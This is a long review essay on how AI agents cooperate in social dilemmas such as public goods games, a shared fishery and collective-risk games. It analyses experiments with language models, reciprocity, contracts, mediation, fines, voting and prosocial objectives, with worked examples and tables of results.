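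For the simplest agents, the probability of overload, calculated directly, is between 26 and 36% at every capacity from one to six. The most advanced agents overloaded the system 91.5% of the time when capacity was one, but almost never when capacity was plentiful. Factions helped under scarcity because they limited how many agents acted together. In groups of 15, they reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 but increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

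The comparison favours the simplest agents, because their designer sets their probability using the ratio of capacity to group size, while the other agents know neither number. Under scarcity, the overload also comes largely from agents disposed to act against their own forecasts. When capacity is one, agents that follow their forecasts expect an overload and mostly hold back, while those that act against their forecasts claim the resource. Because the scoring rewards holding back during an overload, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time, and the biggest winners were mostly agents that held back.

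This experiment shows that added sophistication can make coordination worse, but it provides little evidence on whether better reasoning makes agents less willing to contribute. It also used tiny language models, with at most 410 million parameters. Johnson cites a check by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game, but gives no figures.

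Telling the agents the ratio might help more than giving them better models. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, found in simulated groups that new rules help when they repair how a group builds up shared information, but lose their advantage when a stronger model can do the same work directly.

### Three explanations for lower contributions

The reasoning models may be right that free-riding earns more in a one-shot public goods game. This would explain why o1-mini did not contribute more when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduced the loss from contributing but did not eliminate it. Its contributions fell from 27% to 7%, though in a single run. If this explanation is correct, more reasoning should increase restraint when an agent gains more from restraint than it gives up, as it did for Gemini on the energy reserve.

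But a correct calculation is not enough to make an agent contribute nothing, because the same arithmetic shows that each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. Something else must lead the agent to maximise its own tokens rather than the group's.

That goal may come from the prompt. It clearly did when Willis and colleagues asked for exploitative strategies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no explicit goal, but their agents could see their own total earnings and rank, which may have suggested a competition. When the researchers described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% of decisions to 46%, again in a single run.

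Training is another possible explanation. Reasoning models practise heavily on problems such as mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on one model's answer and nobody else's interests count. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may carry over a win-or-lose outlook from programs built to play poker. That connection is speculative. There is better evidence that training on individual reward can make models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after such training.

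Results from newer models also point to training as an explanation. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma that these models played for ten rounds, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% over successive generations of Google's Flash models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, cooperated most, at 71.5%, while Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models reached about 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally often with its thinking mode (26.5%) and without it (28.5%).

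The last round is especially revealing because nobody can respond to a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish but prudent player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, giving up points it could not recover. Affonso can't rule out that Claude failed to apply the reasoning that would have led it to defect. The results show that more capable models are not always less cooperative, but they come from two-player games and don't show how the same models would treat a resource shared by many.

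Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training two copies of one base model to reason. One copy would practise on tasks that reward its own answer, and the other on equally hard tasks that reward the joint result of several agents. Both would then play a one-shot public goods game and a repeated game in which an agent eventually recovers what it gives up. In each game, researchers would compare short and long reasoning, and prompts that set a goal of individual gain, a goal of the highest group total, or no goal.

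| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning about self-interest | With no stated goal, longer reasoning lowers contributions in the one-shot game and increases restraint in the repeated one, in both copies. |
| Obedience to the prompt | In the one-shot game, longer reasoning lowers contributions when the prompt asks for individual gain and raises them when it asks for the group's total. With no stated goal, it has little effect. |
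| Training on individual reward | With no stated goal, the copy trained on its own answers contributes less than the other, even with short reasoning. |

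## Agents that always give way and agents that reciprocate

An agent can hold back regardless of what its neighbours do, or only as long as they hold back too. While everyone cooperates, agents following either policy give up the same amount, and an observer can't tell them apart. They behave differently once somebody starts taking more.

### What a lone restrained agent loses

Suppose four of the five agents on the lake take 11 tons and one takes 10. Together they remove 54 tons. The remaining 46 grow to 92, so to restore the stock, the agents can take only 42 tons the next month, or 8.4 each. Over the two months, each overfisher gets 19.4 tons, 0.6 less than if everyone had taken 10 in the first month. The restrained agent gets 18.4 tons, which is 1.6 less. Its restraint helped the others, who would each have gotten 19 tons if it had also taken 11.

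Suppose the agents' owners compare catches and copy whichever agent caught most. On any one lake, an agent that takes 11 tons finishes a ton ahead of one that takes 10, so owners will drop the restrained agent even though it made all its neighbours better off. If they compare average catches across many lakes with random groups, the gap shrinks to 0.6 tons, because an overfisher no longer improves its relative position by harming its own neighbours. The overfisher still earns more, so selection by earnings removes restraint in both cases. Restrained agents can last only if they tend to share lakes with each other, because each agent earns 20 tons on a lake where all show restraint and 19 on one where all overfish. Collective strategies survived this way in some of the small groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

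### Reciprocity between two players and in a group

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate in return. Its best-known form is tit for tat, a rule for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma that *The Memory Curse* uses, each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 300. Against tit for tat, a player who always defects therefore gets 100 points more in the first round than a player who always cooperates, but 100 fewer in every later round.

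*SODE* (2026) measures whether language models reciprocate by comparing how often a model cooperates after mutual cooperation and after being exploited by its partner. If the rates are 90% and 30%, for example, the drop is 60 points. An agent that always gives way has a drop of zero, so a partner can keep exploiting it at no risk.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) considers only two-player games, because with two players it is obvious whom to punish. On the lake, an agent may know who took 11 tons, but it can respond only by taking more fish itself, which harms everyone. The original overfisher loses 0.4 tons for each ton taken in retaliation, so at least two neighbours have to retaliate to outweigh the 0.6 tons it gained. The two agents that did nothing then lose another 0.8 tons each.

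Retaliation can also spread. Suppose each agent takes an extra ton whenever any other agent did so the month before, and one agent takes a ton too many by mistake. The other four each take an extra ton the next month. From the third month on, all five take an extra ton every month, because each has seen another agent do so the month before. Each then catches 9 tons a month instead of 10.

### AI agents that give, obey or copy

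Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, asked what kind of AI agent would lead the people around it to contribute more. Although the study, later published in npj Complexity, had no human participants, Kish (2026) wrote in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, an announcement of the work for Michigan State University, where Adami works, that AI agents "override natural human greed".

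Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players in a public goods game played in groups of five, where each player had some probability of contributing. Players who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes. AI agents with a fixed policy replaced some of each player's four neighbours. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, for 10,000 generations each time.

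When the AI agents always contributed, total contributions rose only in proportion to the number of agents, and the players themselves contributed no more than before. This is because, with a multiplier of r, a player gets back r/5 of each unit it contributes, however much its neighbours contribute. Similarly, in the lake example, an eleventh ton is worth 0.6 tons to the taker whatever the others do.

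In another condition, players could set how often the AI agents around them contributed. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* says that this policy "backfired", which is too strong, because players started contributing at the same multiplier as they did without agents, and the agents' contributions were additional. The result also depends on the assumption that an agent's contribution costs the player who controls it nothing. If players had to pay for their agents' contributions, they would have the same reason to withhold those as to withhold their own.

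Only agents that copied the player made players more willing to contribute. A player who contributes then gets r/5 back from its own unit and another r/5 for each neighbour that follows its example. If a share ρ of the four neighbours copy, contributing pays when:

r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

| Share of neighbours that copy | Multiplier at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
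| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The lake has a multiplier of 2, so 37.5% of a selfish agent's neighbours would have to copy it before it had an incentive to stop overfishing. An agent that cares about the others would have to place the same weight, 0.375, on their catches before it stopped. A selfish agent with enough copying neighbours therefore has the same incentive to hold back as an agent that cares about the others.

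The model makes copying easier than it would be in practice. The agents match a player's behaviour in the same round and without errors, and each group has only one player for them to copy. A real agent could respond only to what people did earlier, and in a group with several people it couldn't match them all. The model also ignores what the agents give up by contributing. It therefore shows how such agents might influence people, but not whether anyone would want to own one.

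Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested similar agents with real people. Each of their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game with two other people and a bot. The bot always contributed everything, matched the group's average from the round before, or contributed nothing. Participants saw only the group's total. Compared with participants who had the fully generous bot, those with the matching bot gave 2.8 fewer tokens out of 100, and those with the free-riding bot gave 1.1 more. Both differences could be due to chance.

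These results agree with Hintze and Adami that generous agents don't make people more generous. They are weaker evidence about the effect of agents that copy people, because the groups had too few copying members for the theory to predict an effect. Even if the bot had copied one person perfectly, contributing would have benefited that person only if the multiplier was at least 2, and the experiment used 1.5.

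### How many agents a network needs

Adding more reciprocating agents always helps in Hintze and Adami's model. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), a theoretical study in PNAS, found instead that an intermediate share works best. In its model, each person has four neighbours in a network and can give each neighbour a benefit b at a personal cost c. From time to time, a person copies a neighbour's behaviour, and is more likely to copy neighbours who earn more. Agents occupy random places in the network and never change their policy.

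Some agents behave much like tit for tat, rewarding cooperators and giving defectors nothing. Others are neutral and don't affect anyone's earnings. In the main example, the cost is about 29% of the benefit. Fu and colleagues' formula then predicts that 42% of people will cooperate in the long run if there are no agents. Adding agents changes the prediction as follows:

| Type of agent | Share needed for most people to cooperate | Best share | Cooperation at the best share |
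|---|---|---|---|
| Like tit for tat | 5% | 41% | 78% |
| Neutral | 17% | 48% | 56% |

Even neutral agents help, because some of them occupy places in the network where a defector could have exploited a cooperator. Too few agents give cooperators too little protection, but too many leave people with hardly any human neighbours, so cooperators can't form clusters and defectors seldom have a cooperator next to them to copy. As agents fill the network, cooperation returns to 50%, because earnings no longer influence which behaviour spreads.

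This decline depends partly on the main model's assumption that people copy only other people. Fu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension. If people could also learn from the agents, having many cooperative agents might do less harm.

The same formula implies that agents that always cooperate would have no effect. The agents' effect is proportional to 2(a − d) + 2c, where a is what a cooperator earns from an agent and d is what a defector earns. This comes to 2b for agents that resemble tit for tat and 2c for neutral ones. An agent that always cooperates gives b to everyone, so a cooperator earns b − c from it, a defector earns b, and the total is zero. If the network alone doesn't make most people cooperate, adding any number of these agents won't either. Fu and colleagues also simulated agents run by language models, some of which always cooperated, and report that the number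 of agents needed depends on how strictly they police their neighbours.

The theory may not apply to networks made up only of language models. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that models did not distinguish between a fixed network and random encounters, and that they responded less to others' behaviour than people do. An agent that responds little to how its neighbours treat it gives them little reason to cooperate.

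### Fixed contributions in the collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues tested whether language models change how much they contribute depending on the risk and on their partners. As in the original collective-risk dilemma, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise a total of 120, which is worth doing only if the probability of disaster is above 50%.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. On average, they paid almost the same at risks below 50% as at risks above it. At a risk of 10%, each kept about 20 units but could have expected 36 if nobody had paid. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, paid about 35.

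Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers asked in separate calls which choice paid better, three of the models mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but their contributions hardly differed between the two. Four of the models also paid when there was no risk. Strong risk aversion wouldn't explain that, although it might lead a player to pay the same at every positive risk. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, only GPT-5.6 Luna began adjusting its contributions to the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

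In the games so far, all six players were copies of one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in every round in almost every game. It might have been following the rule "always contribute 2" or "contribute 2 as long as the others do". Its behavior would be the same under either rule, because no copy ever gives another a reason to stop. To find out which rule an agent follows, researchers have to give it partners that behave differently.

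Huynh and colleagues therefore placed each model with five scripted partners. In both cases below, the model's best response is to contribute nothing, because the group either cannot reach the target or is certain to reach it without the model's help.

| Model | Units paid in self-play | Units paid beside five partners that pay nothing | Units paid beside five partners that pay the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
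| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The models were not told that their partners followed a script, so contributing in the early rounds was reasonable. Claude's behavior looks most like reciprocity, since it contributed about twice as much with generous partners as with free-riders. GPT-5.6 Luna took advantage of generous partners. Gemini contributed roughly 2 units a round and stopped once its contributions could no longer affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after that point, which no belief about their partners could justify.

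### Which contributors selection keeps

Of the five models, Grok comes closest to giving unconditionally, and its partners benefited greatly. Groups of six Qwens never reached the target in 60 games, but 25 of 30 groups with one Grok and five Qwens did. At a risk of 90%, the Qwens in these mixed groups earned an average of 13.5 units each, compared with 2.2 in all-Qwen groups. Grok earned only 8.8, which puts it in the same position as the restrained agent on the lake.

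The other models, apart from Qwen, contributed less when more of their partners were Groks. In a group with five Groks, one GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average. At 90% risk it earned 30.6, compared with 5.8 for each Grok. This is consistent with theory. FARI's *art of compensation* (2024) models a collective-risk dilemma shared by players who adapt and artificial agents that don't, and Huynh and colleagues cite its prediction that the adaptive players will compensate for what the agents do. Some of what an unconditional giver contributes may therefore replace other players' contributions instead of adding to them.

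Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copy models that earn more. Grok nearly disappeared unless earnings had very little influence on copying. The model that replaced it depended on population size. When six agents formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and skipped the tenth. At 90% risk, the populations produced by selection would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents in random groups, Gemini took over at risks of 50% and 90%.

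The payoffs at 90% risk explain the change. When one Qwen joins five Geminis, the group often misses its target, and the Qwen earns 9.5 units on average while the Geminis earn 9.2. In a population of six, this group is the whole population, so the Qwen does slightly better than everyone else and the others copy it. In a population of 30, most Geminis play in groups without a Qwen and earn 20, so the Qwen does much worse than most of the population.

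A larger population doesn't help restraint survive on the lake in the same way. A Qwen agent that makes its group miss the target suffers the loss too, whereas an overfisher is still 0.6 tons ahead after bearing its share of the damage. Selection among many groups can favour an agent that contributes its share when withholding it would hurt the agent itself, but not one that gives something up for the group at a net loss to itself.

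The winner could also change with the set of candidates or the wording of the prompt. Without Qwen among the candidates, GPT-5.6 Luna would have won in the single group. The payoffs all come from one version of the prompt, and how often Qwen skipped the last round varied a lot with the wording. At 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations, although its groups earned far less than they could have by paying nothing.

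### The case for giving unconditionally

Unconditional giving still has some advantages. The rule is simple, other agents can predict it, and it never sets off a spiral of retaliation. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) found some support for it in a model of people playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. When earnings had little influence on which behaviour people copied, AI agents that helped everyone produced more cooperation than agents that helped only cooperators. The selective agents produced more cooperation when people were quick to copy higher earners. A designer would therefore need to know how readily people copy higher earners before choosing between the two kinds of agent.

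Predictability helped groups in the collective-risk game. Groups of Geminis, which paid the same amount every round, always reached the target. GPT-5.6 Luna responded more to the state of the fund, and this sometimes caused its groups to fail. If a group was slightly ahead of schedule before the last round, one player could safely skip its payment, but often too many did. Only 27% of groups that were slightly ahead reached the target, compared with 92% of those exactly on schedule.

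However, agents that contribute only a fixed fair share leave no margin for a partner that defaults. Groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. All 30 groups of five Claudes and one Qwen reached it, because the Claudes tended to contribute slightly more than their share. A small surplus can be worthwhile as insurance. Grok contributed far more than insurance required, and selection removed it almost every time.

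The models that followed the simple rule of paying 20 units at every level of risk did well when the risk was high, but wasted most of that money when it was low.

The argument about retaliation is strongest on the lake, where one mistake can lead five strict reciprocators to overfish permanently. An agent that always takes 10 tons never contributes to such a spiral. But reciprocators can also avoid it if they ignore a neighbour's first extra ton and respond only when the same neighbour does it again. Each of the others then loses 0.4 tons from a single mistake, and the overfishing doesn't spread. Reciprocators still respond to a persistent overfisher, but their extra fishing also harms the agents who held back, because it can't be directed at one neighbour. A fine would harm only the overfisher.

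## Contracts, sanctions and votes that make restraint pay

A fine changes how much an agent gains from taking an extra ton, without changing the agent's preferences. If an overfisher on the five-agent lake must give its gain of 0.6 tons to the other four, it breaks even, and any larger fine makes restraint the better choice whatever the others do. If the fine is split equally among all five agents, the offender gets a fifth of it back. It then loses only 80% of the fine, so the fine must be 0.75 tons to cancel the gain.

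With n agents, the two thresholds are (n − 2)/n and (n − 2)/(n − 1). Both stay below 1, so confiscating the whole extra ton deters overfishing in a group of any size. Fines also take nothing from agents that comply, which is a big advantage over exchanging rewards. In a group of a hundred, exchanging rewards would leave each agent only 2% of its own catch.

The fine works only if someone monitors how much each agent catches. If only one extra ton in four is detected, the fine for each one detected has to be 2.4 tons to have the same effect. The agents also need a reason to accept the rule, and someone has to enforce it.

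### Contracts that agents propose and accept

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents adopt such rules voluntarily. Before play begins, a designated agent proposes a contract that specifies payments between agents for particular actions in particular situations. The payments sum to zero, so the contract redistributes reward without creating any. Any agent can veto the contract. If all accept, agents can still choose any action, but the program makes the specified payments automatically.

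Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. A lone defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. The contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5, so each ends up losing 1.5. Cooperating is then better whether the other player cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Both players accept the contract, because without it they would defect and lose 2 each.

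Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If everyone can observe the whole game, one agent makes the proposal and the available contracts are rich enough, selfish agents reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's plan is its best choice in every situation that could arise, which rules out empty threats. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can keep at most the group's total minus what the others would get without a contract. The proposer can reach that maximum with a contract that punishes every deviation from the best joint plan, so a selfish proposer wants the group's total to be as large as possible.

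The proposer also keeps the entire gain. On the lake, if 10 and 11 tons are the only choices, the five agents would get 19 tons each without a contract and 100 tons between them with one. The proposer can offer a contract that fines overfishing and transfers 1 ton from each of the others to the proposer. The fishery is then efficient and everyone has consented, but the other four still get 19 tons each, so they gain nothing from their restraint, while the proposer gets 24. Limiting the transfers would make the division fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because an efficient outcome is then no longer guaranteed.

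The experiments used groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. Each contract had a single adjustable number. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby paid a fine, split equally among the other agents. In Cleanup, the others paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars, and each step of delay carried a penalty of 100 for the ambulance but only 1 for a car. The ambulance could compensate the cars for letting it through.

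In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts brought groups of all three sizes to the best possible total. Agents that trained separately or could only make voluntary gifts did badly, since a gift doesn't bind anyone. Standard training with contracts was less successful in Harvest and Cleanup, where agents had trouble learning what a contract was worth. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which to propose and accept. With this method, in nearly all the harder games, contracts did at least as well as a single program controlling every agent. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma to solve.

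The designers, though, already knew that picking isolated apples was harmful, and they wrote that into the Harvest contract. The agents only had to find the right penalty for picking them.

### Four ways to change the game for language models

Language models can also draft the rules. *CoopEval* compares four arrangements on the same models and underlying games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the proceeds, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

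- Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's record. In a second version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, a player can let a third party choose its action. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what they do.

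A mediator on the lake could take 10 tons for each agent if all five delegate to it. If any agent stays out, the mediator could take 11 tons for each agent that does delegate. An agent that expects the others to delegate then gets 20 tons by joining them and 19 by staying out and overfishing. The threat that the mediator will let the others overfish too is enough to encourage joining, without any fine. But a single agent that stays out through confusion ends the agreement for everyone.

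For mediation and contracts, every player drafts a proposal and the group votes on which to use. The scores below are scaled so that universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. The last column shows the average score after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average across six models | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
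| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four arrangements can sustain cooperation among selfish players if the game is likely enough to continue and players can see enough of each other's history. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because universal defection is also an equilibrium. The large differences between the scores therefore reflect how well the models used each arrangement. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediation are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, while a record of past games has to be interpreted. The models interpreted records badly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history.

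Reputation may work better if agents can cut their links to defectors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites RepuNet, a system in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% once agents could do this.

Contracts let players move payoffs around, so the average can be high even when a deal is one-sided. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes too generous, a problem that mostly disappeared once selection had removed the models that occasionally defected.

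The last column shows that the arrangements reversed the direction of selection. Without one, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, whereas with one it favoured cooperators. GPT-4o also scored only 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 under contracts, well below most of the newer models, so greater ability seems to have helped. But the simulation only changed how common the same six models were, so it doesn't show whether the arrangements would keep working as models get stronger. None of the six had been trained to find loopholes or exploit the others, and Tewolde lists tests against such agents as future work.

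### Punishment and a voted limit

The program deducts the fines in a contract, so no agent gives up anything to collect them. In many groups, though, the members have to punish offenders themselves. If punishing a neighbour on the lake keeps it from taking one extra ton, each of the other four agents is 0.4 tons better off, or 1.6 tons in total. If the agent that punishes loses more than 0.4 tons but less than 1.6 by doing so, the four gain as a group, but each would rather leave the punishing to another, which makes it another public good.

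Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery with this kind of punishment. Each round, agents decide how much effort to put into fishing, use up a fixed amount of what they own and may pay to punish someone. They also see how well some of the others are doing and can imitate higher earners. Finally, each agent proposes a rule for the group, and they vote on which to adopt. They get no payoff table, so they have to learn from experience what overfishing and punishment do.

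The researchers first ran the simulation with simple programs instead of language models. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the stock ran down sooner. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so it isn't direct evidence that language models need punishment to cooperate.

The simulations with language models varied how fast the fish grew back and whether the agents started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. An altruistic agent might believe in preserving the lake for future generations, while a selfish one might believe in catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. Each simulation lasted up to 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

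When fish were scarce, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their initial beliefs. In the rich environment, where fish grew back quickly, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because some of the altruists caught too little and starved. Mistral Large 3's groups also failed this way on the fishing lake. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich environment. It adjusted its target as it went, while GPT-4o kept nearly the same target throughout.

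With three of the models, Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about higher earners, or both:

| What remained | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Imitation of higher earners only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a group rule only | 27.1 |

Imitation alone added very little, as expected when overfishers look the most successful. The vote helped far more, especially in groups that started out selfish, which lasted an average of 38.2 rounds with the vote alone. Some groups did better with only the vote than with the full system. GPT-4o was an exception, surviving 16.7 rounds with the vote alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

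The winning rule was written in ordinary language, and every agent could read it in the next round. No program checked catches against it, so the agents judged for themselves who had broken it. A vote can therefore help by giving agents a shared target, much as discussion did in GovSim, even when enforcement is loose.

### A proof that rules fall short

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules like these can't be sufficient when agents are selfish. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested players to a good result. The paper combines it with the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen.

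In their model, a rule can distinguish only some of the situations that may arise and has to treat the others alike. The trouble starts when situations that look the same to the rule call for different actions. They measure the resulting loss as a cooperation gap:

Δ(M) = E[W\* − W(M)]

W\* is the highest total payoff possible in a situation, W(M) is the highest total that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium under rule M, and E is the average over all situations. By the theorem, the average gap between W\* and W(M) is above zero for every rule in the class it covers.

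The proof is short because the main assumption contains most of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues assume that under each rule there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome isn't an equilibrium for selfish agents. In that situation even the best equilibrium is worse than the best outcome, so the average gap must be positive. The more important question is how often the assumption holds.

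A fixed cap can fail when the rule can't take account of something the agents know. Suppose the fish left in the lake double in good months but increase by only a quarter in bad ones. The agents know which kind of month it is, but the rule can't depend on it. Starting from a full lake, each agent should take 10 tons in a good month and 4 in a bad one, so no fixed cap is right for both. But a fine of 0.8 tons for every ton above 4, given to the other agents, leads each agent to take the right amount in both.

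| Next ton an agent considers | What it gains before the fine | Choice with a fine of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth ton, bad month | 0.75 | Leaves it |
| Fifth to tenth ton, good month | 1.00 | Takes it |
| Eleventh ton, good month | 0.60 | Leaves it |

In a bad month, each ton above the fourth reduces next month's catch by 1.25 tons, and the agent who takes it bears a fifth of that loss. In a good month, the lake refills completely as long as the group takes no more than 50 tons, so the fifth to tenth tons don't reduce later catches. When everyone takes 10 tons, the fines they pay and receive cancel out. Because the rule sets a price, agents can use what they know to decide how much to take, and the rule doesn't have to include that information. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a rule creates the same game in all situations it doesn't distinguish. Huang and colleagues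 acknowledge that their result fails when contracts can cover everything or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

The fine would be useless if agents could hide their catch. The argument in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is strongest when behaviour is hidden. The May version refers to a loss that "no realistic mechanism" can remove, while the later abstract for the machine learning conference ICML makes the slightly weaker claim that "no common mechanism" can remove it.

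### What prosocial agents add

The proposed remedy is to build agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times the group's total, which is another form of reward mixing. On the lake, λ has to be at least 0.6, the same degree of concern for others as in the earlier designs. Such an agent can use information that no contract mentions, because its objective includes the group's payoff. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding the same concern to every agent never destabilises an equilibrium that was already best for the group.

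In a test of the theory, pairs of models played a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. A contract could require a player to cooperate, but it couldn't distinguish high effort from low. The table shows average scores, as percentages, for reaching the highest joint payoff.

| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | No stated attitude | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
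| In words, not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| In code, enforced | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish models cooperated 82% of the time, but usually with low effort, which the terms didn't cover. When the researchers removed the hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial pairs shrank from about 60 points to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. So enforced rules closed most of the gap when all the relevant behavior was visible.

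The near-perfect scores in the last column are limited evidence of the models' dispositions, because the researchers told those models to maximise exactly what the experiment measured. The results in the middle column are more surprising. Models without a stated attitude hardly ever reached the best outcome without an agreement, but did so most of the time after making one that nobody enforced. Huang and colleagues estimate from simpler games without contracts that four of their five models had a λ near zero. If that is right, a model can give very little weight to its partner's payoff by default and still keep an agreement. Classifying agents as either selfish or prosocial leaves out this possibility.

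The researchers also added contracts to GovSim. Moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings extended survival by about four months and raised the total catch by 120 tons. Enforced contracts did not raise the total catch, and with predictable regrowth they lowered it by 28 tons. The agents tended to set limits far below what the lake could replace, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly wasteful. These losses came from bad drafting, since nothing prevented the agents from writing the ideal contract when regrowth was predictable.

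Even under enforced limits, selfish agents tried to take too much in 28% of rounds, and the program cut their catch to the limit. If enforcement fails, agents restrained only by the program will probably start overfishing at once.

### Whether anyone can check a disposition

The case for relying on rules is that a platform's designer doesn't control the instructions agents receive. Tewolde imagines a platform where agents from different companies trade and share resources. Its designer can't assume that every owner has told their agent to be considerate, or that such an instruction will survive pressure to earn more. But the designer can decide what agents see, what they can agree on and what happens when they break an agreement. A fine of 0.6 tons deters a selfish agent without harming a generous one.

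Dispositions are also hard to verify. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that cooperate because it serves them from agents that value others' welfare for its own sake, and proposes telling them apart by varying the incentives in experiments. On a lake with fines, both kinds take the same 10 tons. Huang and colleagues accept that this is a problem for their proposal, because a single defector can cause a collapse and selfish agents will exploit cooperative ones unless there is a way to certify who is cooperative. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code for the prosocial setting. That might work if the setting is a line in a prompt, although an owner could presumably show one prompt and run another. It would be much harder if the disposition came from training, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's values from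 its weights.

Even a clear rule, such as a catch limit of 10 tons, can't be enforced without reliable information about the catch. Huang and colleagues also had no measure of whether the code enforcing a contract matched the text that the agents had approved. Some limits remain however carefully people write the rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. No rule can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade takes place, that no outside subsidy is needed and that neither party loses by taking part. Two agents trading fishing quotas would face the same problem.

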